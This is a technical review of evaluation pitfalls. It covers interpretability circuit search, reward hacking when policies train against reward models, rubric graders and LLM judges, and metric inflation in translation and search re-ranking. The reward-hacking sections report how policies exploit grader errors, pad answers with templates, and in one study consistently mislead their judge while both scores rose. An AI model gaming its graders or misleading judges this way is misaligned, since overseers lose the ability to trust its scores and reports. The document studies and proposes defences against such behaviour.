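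In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. DAS makes swaps for many pairs of inputs and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's answers match the algorithm's. Researchers then report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs not used in training. The training and the score use the same intervention and the same target, so a high IIA may come from the fitted rotation instead of the network's own mechanism.

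Even a perfect IIA can be misleading about what a variable contains. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a variable that appeared to encode the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100%. Further analysis showed that the variable contained separate representations of the two words, not of their relation.

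### What an unrestricted map can achieve

A rotation is a simple, linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when the map can be any reversible function. They prove that some map then gives a perfect IIA for any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
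- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the original inputs from the activations, since no two inputs produce the same activations. After a swap, the map can compute the answer the algorithm would give and set activations that make the network output it, so the network only passes on the map's result.

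The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks, including some that could not do the task. One task was to decide whether the objects in two pairs either match in both pairs or differ in both. On a small untrained network, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%, although the task has only two possible answers.

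The name-task experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of nearly 100% on untrained models of every size. A random-network control would expose this, because if the real network and all 20 random ones reached 100%, the p-value would be 21/21 = 1.

Powerful maps also removed evidence about where a network stores its variables. On the task with pairs of objects, linear maps had a much lower IIA in the third layer of the trained network, which suggested that the variables were hard to find there. Nonlinear maps had an almost perfect IIA in every layer.

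Subtracting the random networks' score from the real one does not isolate the genuine part, because how well a map can exploit a network depends on more than whether the network follows the algorithm. For example, the two smallest Pythia models had a lower IIA after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training made the information in these models harder for the map to reach.

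### Restricting the map and testing it on new cases

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define what it means to implement an algorithm relative to a permitted class of maps. They illustrate why the class matters with a circuit for the same task. One part of the circuit checks whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all the inputs. No part checks only the second pair, but the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine the result for the second, so a suitable map can make the circuit appear to include that check.

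The case for linear maps is mostly empirical. Geiger, Harding and Icard list many studies that found variables using linear maps, and they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks do store some variables nonlinearly. Because all the listed studies assumed that linear maps would work, the lack of a counterexample is weaker evidence than it seems.

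Sutter and colleagues found that as the largest Pythia model learned the name task, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability. The most complex nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training. This favours linear maps, but they say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they may be learning part of the task too.

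Another remedy is to test the map on cases that differ more from its training data. Sutter and colleagues already measured IIA on held-out data, but when they used different names for training and testing in the name task, the IIA was low. Some of the earlier success therefore depended on names the map had seen in training. An evaluator could also train the map on swaps of one variable and test it on swaps of two at once.

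### Choosing a check

A new search method should first face networks with a built-in mechanism, because only there can researchers compare its output with the right answer. A claim about a particular trained network needs a random control that fits the claim:

| What the researcher randomises | What a clearly higher real score suggests |
|---|---|
| All the weights | The result depends on training |
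| The layers above the trained embeddings | The trained layers preserve or add information that random layers lose |
| One block of layers | Training of that block matters |
| The labels used to fit a probe | The probe found a real relation between activations and labels |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some of these controls, such as randomly rotating a layer's activations, take at most one run of the network. But that control is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn to undo the rotation. A learned alignment needs a random control with a map of the same complexity and a test on new content.

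A method that passes all these checks can recover known mechanisms in small networks, gets a score that depends on what the real network learned, and works on new cases. But its explanation may not be the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output when B is set to zero, and a circuit with only B does the same when A is set to zero. Both are therefore as faithful as the full circuit.

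Further interventions can distinguish between the remaining explanations. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the full circuit. The interventions to try are obvious in this network, but finding them in a large network is an open problem.

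## Scoring a policy trained against a reward model or a judge

A circuit search does not change the network, but reinforcement learning updates it hundreds of times based on one grader's scores. At first, those scores may measure quality fairly, because the developers tested the grader on the kind of answer the policy writes at that stage. But each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that score highly only because the grader overrates them. Once real improvements become hard to find, most of the further rise in the score comes from the grader overrating answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

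A grader's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how good the trained policy will be. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy that errors on answers the policy almost never writes hardly matter. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because it stops the policy from settling on that answer. When they weighted each error by its likely harm, the weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. Developers therefore have to check the policy while it trains.

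### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. Repeatedly asking people to score a policy was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a smaller model and scored the results with both that model and the gold model.

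The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. Two formulas fit the gold score R, counted from the starting policy's score:

best of n outputs: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes the loss from exploiting the small model's errors. Each method has its own values. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n selection. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 outputs per prompt, and the gain is gone when d reaches 5. Picking the best of 16 gives a d of about 1.35 and a gold score of 0.99, which captures most of the possible gain well before the decline begins. Under the formula for reinforcement learning,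 the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. Developers often penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

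The gold model and the small models were all built on GPT-3, so the gap between their scores excludes any errors they share. If GPT-3 reward models all overrate confident wording, for example, a policy that learns to write confidently will appear to improve even on the gold model's score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that correlation between reward models may keep the results from carrying over to real training.

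### How much related reward models overrate each other's choices

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of one such link. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. On ordinary test data, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate.

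The differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of several outputs and the others scored its choice. Models from its own pretraining run scored the choice higher than models from other runs. The gap persisted in the larger models. Two reward models can therefore share errors just because they started from the same pretrained weights. Even the models from separate runs had the same architecture, text source and preference data.

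A larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the training grader showed some policies getting worse late in training. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on these preferences, showed more of this decline. A reference grader that shares the training grader's labels can therefore miss part of the damage.

Researchers still use reference graders that are closely related to the policies they grade. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models that answer questions about images and used a larger Qwen3-VL model as the judge. Under the simplest reward, the judge found hacking in 42.6% of the smallest policy's answers and 18.3% of the largest policy's. The largest policy may have hacked less, but the judge, being from the same family, may also have missed faults in answers that resembled its own.

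### Exploiting a rubric's grader

Much recent training uses rubrics. Each question has a rubric of weighted criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms". A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study published in May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used this method to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions.

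Each run used one of two training graders. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects. The panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply. The panel's score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. To find out how much of the training score was false, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit:

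exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the training grader newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. The whole panel accepts the first and rejects the second, and two of its three members reject the third. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%, because a split verdict doesn't count as a rejection. Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative. One panel member, GPT-5.4, comes from the same developer as both training graders, and if it makes the same mistake as they do, the false credit isn't counted.

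Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer merely implied, or accepted a related statement in place of the required one. The mix of these mistakes barely changed during training.

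The rate can rise even when the number of false credits doesn't. If a checkpoint brings 60 genuine new credits and 40 false ones, the rate is 40%. If the policy then stops improving and the next checkpoint brings only 20 genuine credits and another 40 false ones, the rate rises to 67%. This probably explains some of the rise in medicine, since the panel's score had levelled off. The number of false credits is therefore worth plotting alongside the rate.

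The low exploitation rate under the strong grader may also miss mistakes that the grader shares with the panel. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical experts, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 on its own, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. By this measure the strong grader is about as good as the panel, so the low rate shows that the two agree.

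HealthBench provides a check with different questions and different, physician-written rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the medical policies on 1,000 of its conversations. The score of the policy trained against the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained against the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. The decline under the weak grader is probably real, even though GPT-4.1 and both training graders are OpenAI models, because a shared bias towards the policy's late answers would have hidden it.

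### A signal from the policy itself

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no grader. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, and the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds these answers with and without the rubric in its prompt:

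gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

A token is a word or part of a word. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it would write if it could read it.

This works only if the answers written with the rubric stay good. Under the weak grader, where they were most at risk of getting worse, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine throughout training, far above the policy's ordinary answers.

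Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap and the panel's score reached their best values within 100 steps of each other, while the training grader's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint. In medical runs with the weak grader and three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's best value lost at most 0.13% of the panel's scale, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training grader's highest score.

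### When the rubric is at fault

The panel, the training grader and the self-internalization gap all use the same rubric, so all three omit anything important that it leaves out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel members compare the policy from the strong-grader medical run with the original model, both with and without the rubric.

The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

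The rubrics help explain this result, because about 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalizes errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and incorrect claims increased along with total claims.

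The judges without the rubric still had instructions, which amounted to a different rubric. The prompt asked for a conciseness score and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This probably accounts for some of the preference for the original model. The effect was much smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the trained policy lost only 0.24 points overall. But factual correctness scores fell on both sets of questions and with all three judges.

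A stronger training grader also reduced this problem. GPT-5.4's ratings without the rubric showed an overall loss in medicine of 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31.

Each check in this study removes some of what the evaluation shares with the training grader and leaves the rest in place:

| Check | No longer shared | Still shared |
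|---|---|---|
| Panel with the rubric | The grading model | The rubric |
| Self-internalization gap | The grading model | The rubric |
| HealthBench | The grading model, rubric and questions | The grading model's developer |
| Panel without the rubric | The grading model and rubric | Mistakes common to leading language models |

People who know medicine would have to read the answers to find the mistakes in the last row.

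### Whether a biased judge could produce the same curves

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) score a policy with two judges every 20 training steps. GPT-4o-mini, the training grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference grader, mark the same answers to held-out questions, whose rubrics share no criteria with the training rubrics.

In medicine, the reference score of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training grader climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

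Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't create this pattern. If a judge always adds 10 points, its curve moves up by 10 and keeps its shape. Each score is quality plus bias, so subtracting one judge's score from the other's cancels the quality and leaves the difference between the two biases. If both biases are constant, the gap between the scores is constant too.

The argument holds for a bias that adds a constant, but a grader can also be consistent in the sense that its error rates stay fixed. Suppose the training grader passes 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the reference grader passes 95% and 20%. If the policy's accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, the training grader's score falls from 81.5% to 72.5% and the reference grader's from 72.5% to 57.5%. The gap widens from 9 to 15 points, but both scores fall because each grader passes a larger share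 of right answers than wrong ones. With fixed error rates like these, the gap can widen, but one score can't rise while the other falls. Yang and colleagues observed the two scores moving in opposite directions, which is a stronger sign than a widening gap.

A bias can also grow as the policy's answers change. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking in exactly this way, as growth in the average bias of the judge's score during training. The same can happen to the reference grader. In the following examples, the training grader's bias starts at +10 and the reference grader's at 0:

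| Change in bias | True quality | Training grader's score | Reference grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grader's rises to +25 | 50 → 45 | 60 → 70 | 50 → 45 |
| Training grader's rises to +15, reference grader's falls to −10 | 50 → 55 | 60 → 70 | 50 → 45 |
| Training grader's rises to +25, reference grader's rises to +15 | 50 → 45 | 60 → 70 | 50 → 60 |

The first two rows give identical curves, although quality falls in the first and rises in the second. The second case could occur if the reference grader gives low scores to a new style that readers find helpful. Yang and colleagues concede that their test can't exclude this, so they also looked at the answers. Those from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science every one reached the length limit. An unfair reference grader is therefore an unlikely explanation here.

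The third row is more dangerous, because both scores rise while quality falls. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a real case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of their reference grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Some judges gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the grader's written reasoning.

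The judges that scored directly produced the usual divergence. With the judges that had learned the reasoning, both scores rose to high levels. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it consistently misled the judge instead of doing the task. The policy also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

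The judges seem to have picked up the shared weakness from the reference grader's reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained judges that reasoned but had never seen that reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the reference grader almost as well as the judge trained on the reasoning did (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies trained on these judges showed the usual divergence. An evaluator who looked only at agreement could not have told which judge would defeat the two-score test.

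### Dropping part of the rubric at each step

Yang and colleagues also propose *rubric dropout*, which leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. This makes it less reliable for a policy to learn one template that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well-organized" on every question. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

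Dropping some of the criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, with half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Its average between steps 400 and 600 was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it. In medicine, dropout raised the average only from 28.2% to 30.1%. The peaks were nearly the same with and without dropout, so a developer who stops training near the peak gains little from it.

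Most of these results come from a single run per setting. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, in which a 4-billion-parameter medical policy was trained with half the criteria dropped. It averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another. The policy averaged 23.2% without dropout, so whether dropout helped depends on the run. The 7-point gain in science is larger than this variation.

Similar criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant that groups similar criteria and drops them together removes the requirement half the time. This variant had higher reference scores in all six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report, though the earlier runs for the repeated medical policy show the opposite order. Neither version can penalize a fault the rubric never mentions.

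### Ensembles of training graders

Another remedy is to train against several graders at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined five reward models in three ways. They took the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

reward = average − λ × variance

Suppose four models give an answer a score of 2 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7. The average is 3 and the lowest score is 2. The variance is 4, so subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance from the average gives a penalized reward of 1, which leaves little incentive for the policy to exploit the fifth model's mistake. If all five models make the same mistake, the variance is zero, and the average, the lowest score and the penalized reward are all 7.

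Coste and colleagues used a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a larger reward model as the standard of quality. When a system picked the best of up to 12,500 outputs, quality did not eventually decline under the lowest-score and penalized methods. Ensembles improved the final quality by about 30%, and by up to 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

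These results are probably too optimistic for real training. The larger reward model both supplied the labels and defined quality, so a systematic fault in its preferences could not count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from people and got weaker results. When a single reward model picked the best summaries of forum posts, its choices beat the starting policy's output 85.3% of the time. An ensemble from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble from five separate pretraining runs reached 90%.

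Even the more varied ensemble did not stop reward hacking. In one task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In another task, the summaries doubled in length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a general reason. If the members of an ensemble share a bias, training still converges, but towards the policy that suits their biased average.

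In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on school mathematics, where the right answers are known. They rewarded it according to how likely an evaluator was to reply "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. When the model was its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training while the reward kept rising.

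They then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the Qwen3 model itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed as the reward rose. The policy had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted, even though they came from four different families.

Giving the evaluator the correct answers to some of the questions worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when it had answers to 10% of the questions and declined only slightly when it had 1%.

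### Monitoring a training run

A developer can combine these checks by plotting several curves on a fixed set of questions that the policy never trains on:

| Curve | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader's score and a reference grader's score | Every 20 to 25 steps | Errors of the training grader that the reference grader doesn't share |
| Number and rate of false new credits, or the self-internalization gap | Every 20 to 25 steps | When training stops producing real gains on the rubric |
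| Wins against the starting model, judged without the rubric | Every 50 to 100 steps | Faults in the rubric |
| Accuracy on questions with known answers | Every 20 to 25 steps | Errors common to all the graders |
| Answer length and the share of answers that use lists | Every 20 to 25 steps | A template spreading across questions |

The reference grader should come from a different developer than the training grader, and neither should have learned from the other's scores or reasoning. The rubric for the test questions should also have a different author.

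A single low score is not a reason to stop training. If the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, the average change over 300 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 2-point fall in the panel's medical score could be chance. A reasonable rule is to stop when the reference score has stayed below its peak for four checks in a row while the training grader's score has kept rising, and then return to the checkpoint where the reference score peaked. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, this rule would have ended training around step 320 instead of step 600.

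Training should also pause, even if the reference score is still rising, when accuracy on the questions with known answers falls, judges without the rubric begin to prefer the starting model, or both graders' scores jump together. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reference score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, once the policies had probably learned to mislead the judges. Someone should read a random sample of perhaps 100 answers before training resumes.

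Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reference score also inflates that score, for the same reason that choosing the best of 16 outputs does. The developer should therefore report the chosen policy's score on new questions, from a grader that was not used to train it or to decide when to stop training.

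## Scoring systems that used the metric to choose their output

Many translation and search systems score several possible outputs with a metric and submit the one that scores highest. If an evaluator then grades the system with the same metric, the higher score combines real improvement with inflation, as in the best-of-16 example, and the evaluator has to find out how much of the increase is real.

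### Choosing a translation by a metric

Most translation metrics compare a system's translation with a reference translation written by a person. BLEU and chrF count matching words or characters. COMET, BLEURT, xCOMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and some versions need no reference.

A system translating a new sentence has no reference translation, so *minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* uses the system's own candidates as references. The system generates many translations, the metric compares each with the others, and the system keeps the one with the highest average score. For example, if the metric gives translations A and B a similarity of 80, A and C 70, and B and C 90, the averages are 75 for A, 85 for B and 80 for C, so the system submits B.

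The evaluator later compares the selected translation with a human reference that played no part in the selection. The score can still be inflated, because some of a metric's errors don't depend on the reference. If COMET overrates a certain phrasing whatever the reference, translations with that phrasing tend to be selected and then score well in the evaluation.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this *metric interference*. They measured it with a translation model, Tower-v2 7B, that wrote 20 candidates for each sentence. The comparison is greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable next token at each step and no metric is involved. These are the English–Chinese results (lower is better for MetricX):

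| Translation chosen by | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

Choosing translations by their COMET scores raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered BLEU by more than 4. Between systems that don't choose their output this way, a COMET gain of that size would mean people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. The fall in BLEU doesn't prove the translations got worse, because BLEU also gives low scores to good translations that use different words from the reference. LLM judges showed the same pattern. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose the Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell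 from 81.58 to 80.78.

### Why another neural metric gives only partial protection

A common precaution is to choose the output with one metric and evaluate it with another. In the table, xCOMET and MetricX scores both improved when systems chose translations with COMET or BLEURT. Either the translations were better, or the neural metrics make similar errors.

Pombal and colleagues compared changes in COMET and chrF on individual sentences. They first compared greedy translations from a 70-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter one, where the improvement did not come from using a metric to choose translations. COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from using COMET to choose translations, this fell to about 63%, and in roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Even sentences with no change in chrF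 gained almost 2 COMET points on average.

Choosing by BLEURT distorted COMET in a similar way, though less strongly. COMET fell slightly in the table, but chrF fell by more than 4 points, and such a drop would normally come with a larger fall in COMET. The two neural metrics' scores have a correlation of 0.75, so a translation that scores too high on one probably scores too high on the other.

Human ratings give stronger evidence than chrF. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) used Gemini 1.0 Pro to generate 128 candidate translations per sentence, and human raters marked errors in the chosen translations for six language pairs. Choosing by a single neural metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. The raters found translations chosen with the reference-free version of MetricX worse than greedy ones, although six other neural metrics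 scored them higher.

In one example, a Chinese customer asks whether an item has been sent, and the seller replies that it hasn't and will go out in the afternoon. Choosing the output with either MetricX or xCOMET gave a fluent but wrong translation, in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. MetricX scored this translation much better than the correct greedy translation, and xCOMET scored it very slightly better. COMET and another metric, CometKiwi, scored it worse.

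When Kovacs and colleagues ranked candidate translations by several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank, raters found significantly fewer or less serious errors than in the greedy translations. This method also makes the translations harder to evaluate, because a developer who uses every good metric for selection has none left to check the result.

Earlier studies found that people prefer translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older models often wrote awkward sentences, which selection removed, while newer models are already fluent and gain less from selection. Evaluators therefore have to measure again, for each new model, how much of a metric's gain is real.

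Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the inflation during selection in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. With a small translation model and 256 candidates, choosing by COMET raised the COMET score by 8.0 points and lowered BLEU by 0.5. Their method puts all the pairwise scores in a table and keeps only the strongest patterns, on the theory that the rest is noise. This can remove odd scores for particular pairs, but it is less likely to help when a metric overrates one candidate against every other, because that is also a strong pattern.

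### Filtering training data by a metric

A metric can also influence a system indirectly, by selecting its training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 translated examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples at random or took those that a metric scored highest. The English–Chinese results were:

| Training data chosen by | BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
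|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 21.70 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.16 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 24.16 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 23.07 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Every filter beat random selection on all four metrics, including BLEU, which suggests that much of the gain is probably real. But on each neural metric, the best-scoring model was the one trained on data selected with that same metric, so these scores can't show which filter is best.

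The inflation seems weaker when a metric is used to filter training data than when it is used in MBR decoding. In translation from German or Chinese into English, the model trained on data selected with CometKiwi came first on every metric, even those used to select the other models' data. Filtering only influences what the model learns, whereas MBR decoding uses the metric to select the exact sentence that the evaluator will score.

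### Correcting the metric's scores

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. To correct COMET, it works as follows:

1. Collect translations from one or more systems that did not use COMET.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
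4. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

Suppose translations from unaffected systems usually get a COMET score of 86 when they have a certain combination of chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. If the affected system's translation has the same combination but a COMET score of 89, MINTADJUST gives it 86.

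They tested this on a 2024 translation competition with 11 language pairs. One entry, a version of Tower-v2 that chose its translations by COMET, ranked first in every pair by automatic metrics but not by human ratings. The test measures how closely a metric matches people on which of two systems is better and how certain the difference is, with 1 as perfect agreement. Every comparison includes the affected system:

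| Metric | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMET, corrected by MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Across all systems, the correction made almost no difference (0.8278 against 0.8277). The gain among strong systems was also small, and about 60% of it came from one language pair, Japanese–Chinese. For English–Ukrainian with all systems included, agreement with people fell from 0.81 to 0.72. Switching to MetricX or chrF, the usual precaution, did worse than keeping the uncorrected COMET.

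Other versions of MINTADJUST did better. The best, which learned from all the other competitors' translations and used only reference-based metrics, reached 0.866. But it was the best of 18 versions scored on the same competition, so its lead is probably overstated, for the same reason that the score of the best of 16 outputs is inflated.

MINTADJUST assumes that, apart from the inflation in COMET, the normal relationship between COMET and the other metrics still holds for the affected system. This assumption can fail if the other neural metrics are inflated too. If choosing by COMET inflates COMET by 2 points, and also raises the other metrics by as much as they usually rise with a 0.8-point COMET gain, the correction removes only 1.2 of the 2 points. The correction can also remove a real improvement that only COMET detects. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are biased and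 hope that using many different metrics dilutes the bias.

### How a judge becomes part of a search engine

*Re-ranking* is the step in search that corresponds to MBR decoding. A search engine first retrieves perhaps 100 passages with a fast method. An LLM then reads each passage with the query and grades its relevance, and the engine sorts the passages by grade, keeping the original order for ties. An LLM judge that evaluates search engines does the same grading. If its grades match the re-ranker's, the engine has put its passages in the best possible order by the judge's standard, as BM25 does when its own results define relevance.

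*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) shows how little re-ranking differs from judging relevance. The researchers turned eight existing re-rankers into judges, either by using their "true" or "false" answers directly or by counting every passage above a set score as relevant. In roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons, these judges matched human assessors at least as closely as Umbrela, the LLM-based judge from Clarke and Dietz's study, did.

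Each of these judges tended to score its own re-ranker highest. That is almost guaranteed, because all the re-rankers sorted the same 1,000 passages, and a re-ranker that sorts by score puts every passage it scores as relevant first. Other re-rankers from the same family usually came next, which is more informative. Two older families, monoT5 and RankLLaMA, also scored each other well above Rank1, a newer family that writes out its reasoning, and sometimes scored Rank1 close to plain BM25. Rank1 scored well above BM25 on human labels, which probably still underrate it because the assessors had never labelled many of the passages it ranked highly.

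### Why validation on older systems may not carry over

Developers usually justify an LLM judge by showing that it ranks a set of existing systems much as people do. Dietz argues that this validation becomes outdated. Once a judge has been validated, developers find that using it inside their systems improves them, and more developers start doing so. The judge then scores systems that contain it, although it was validated mostly on systems that did not. Its scores increasingly reflect how well a system predicts the judge's ratings, so worse systems can rank above better ones and other developers may copy them. Dietz calls this the *co-adaptation spiral*.

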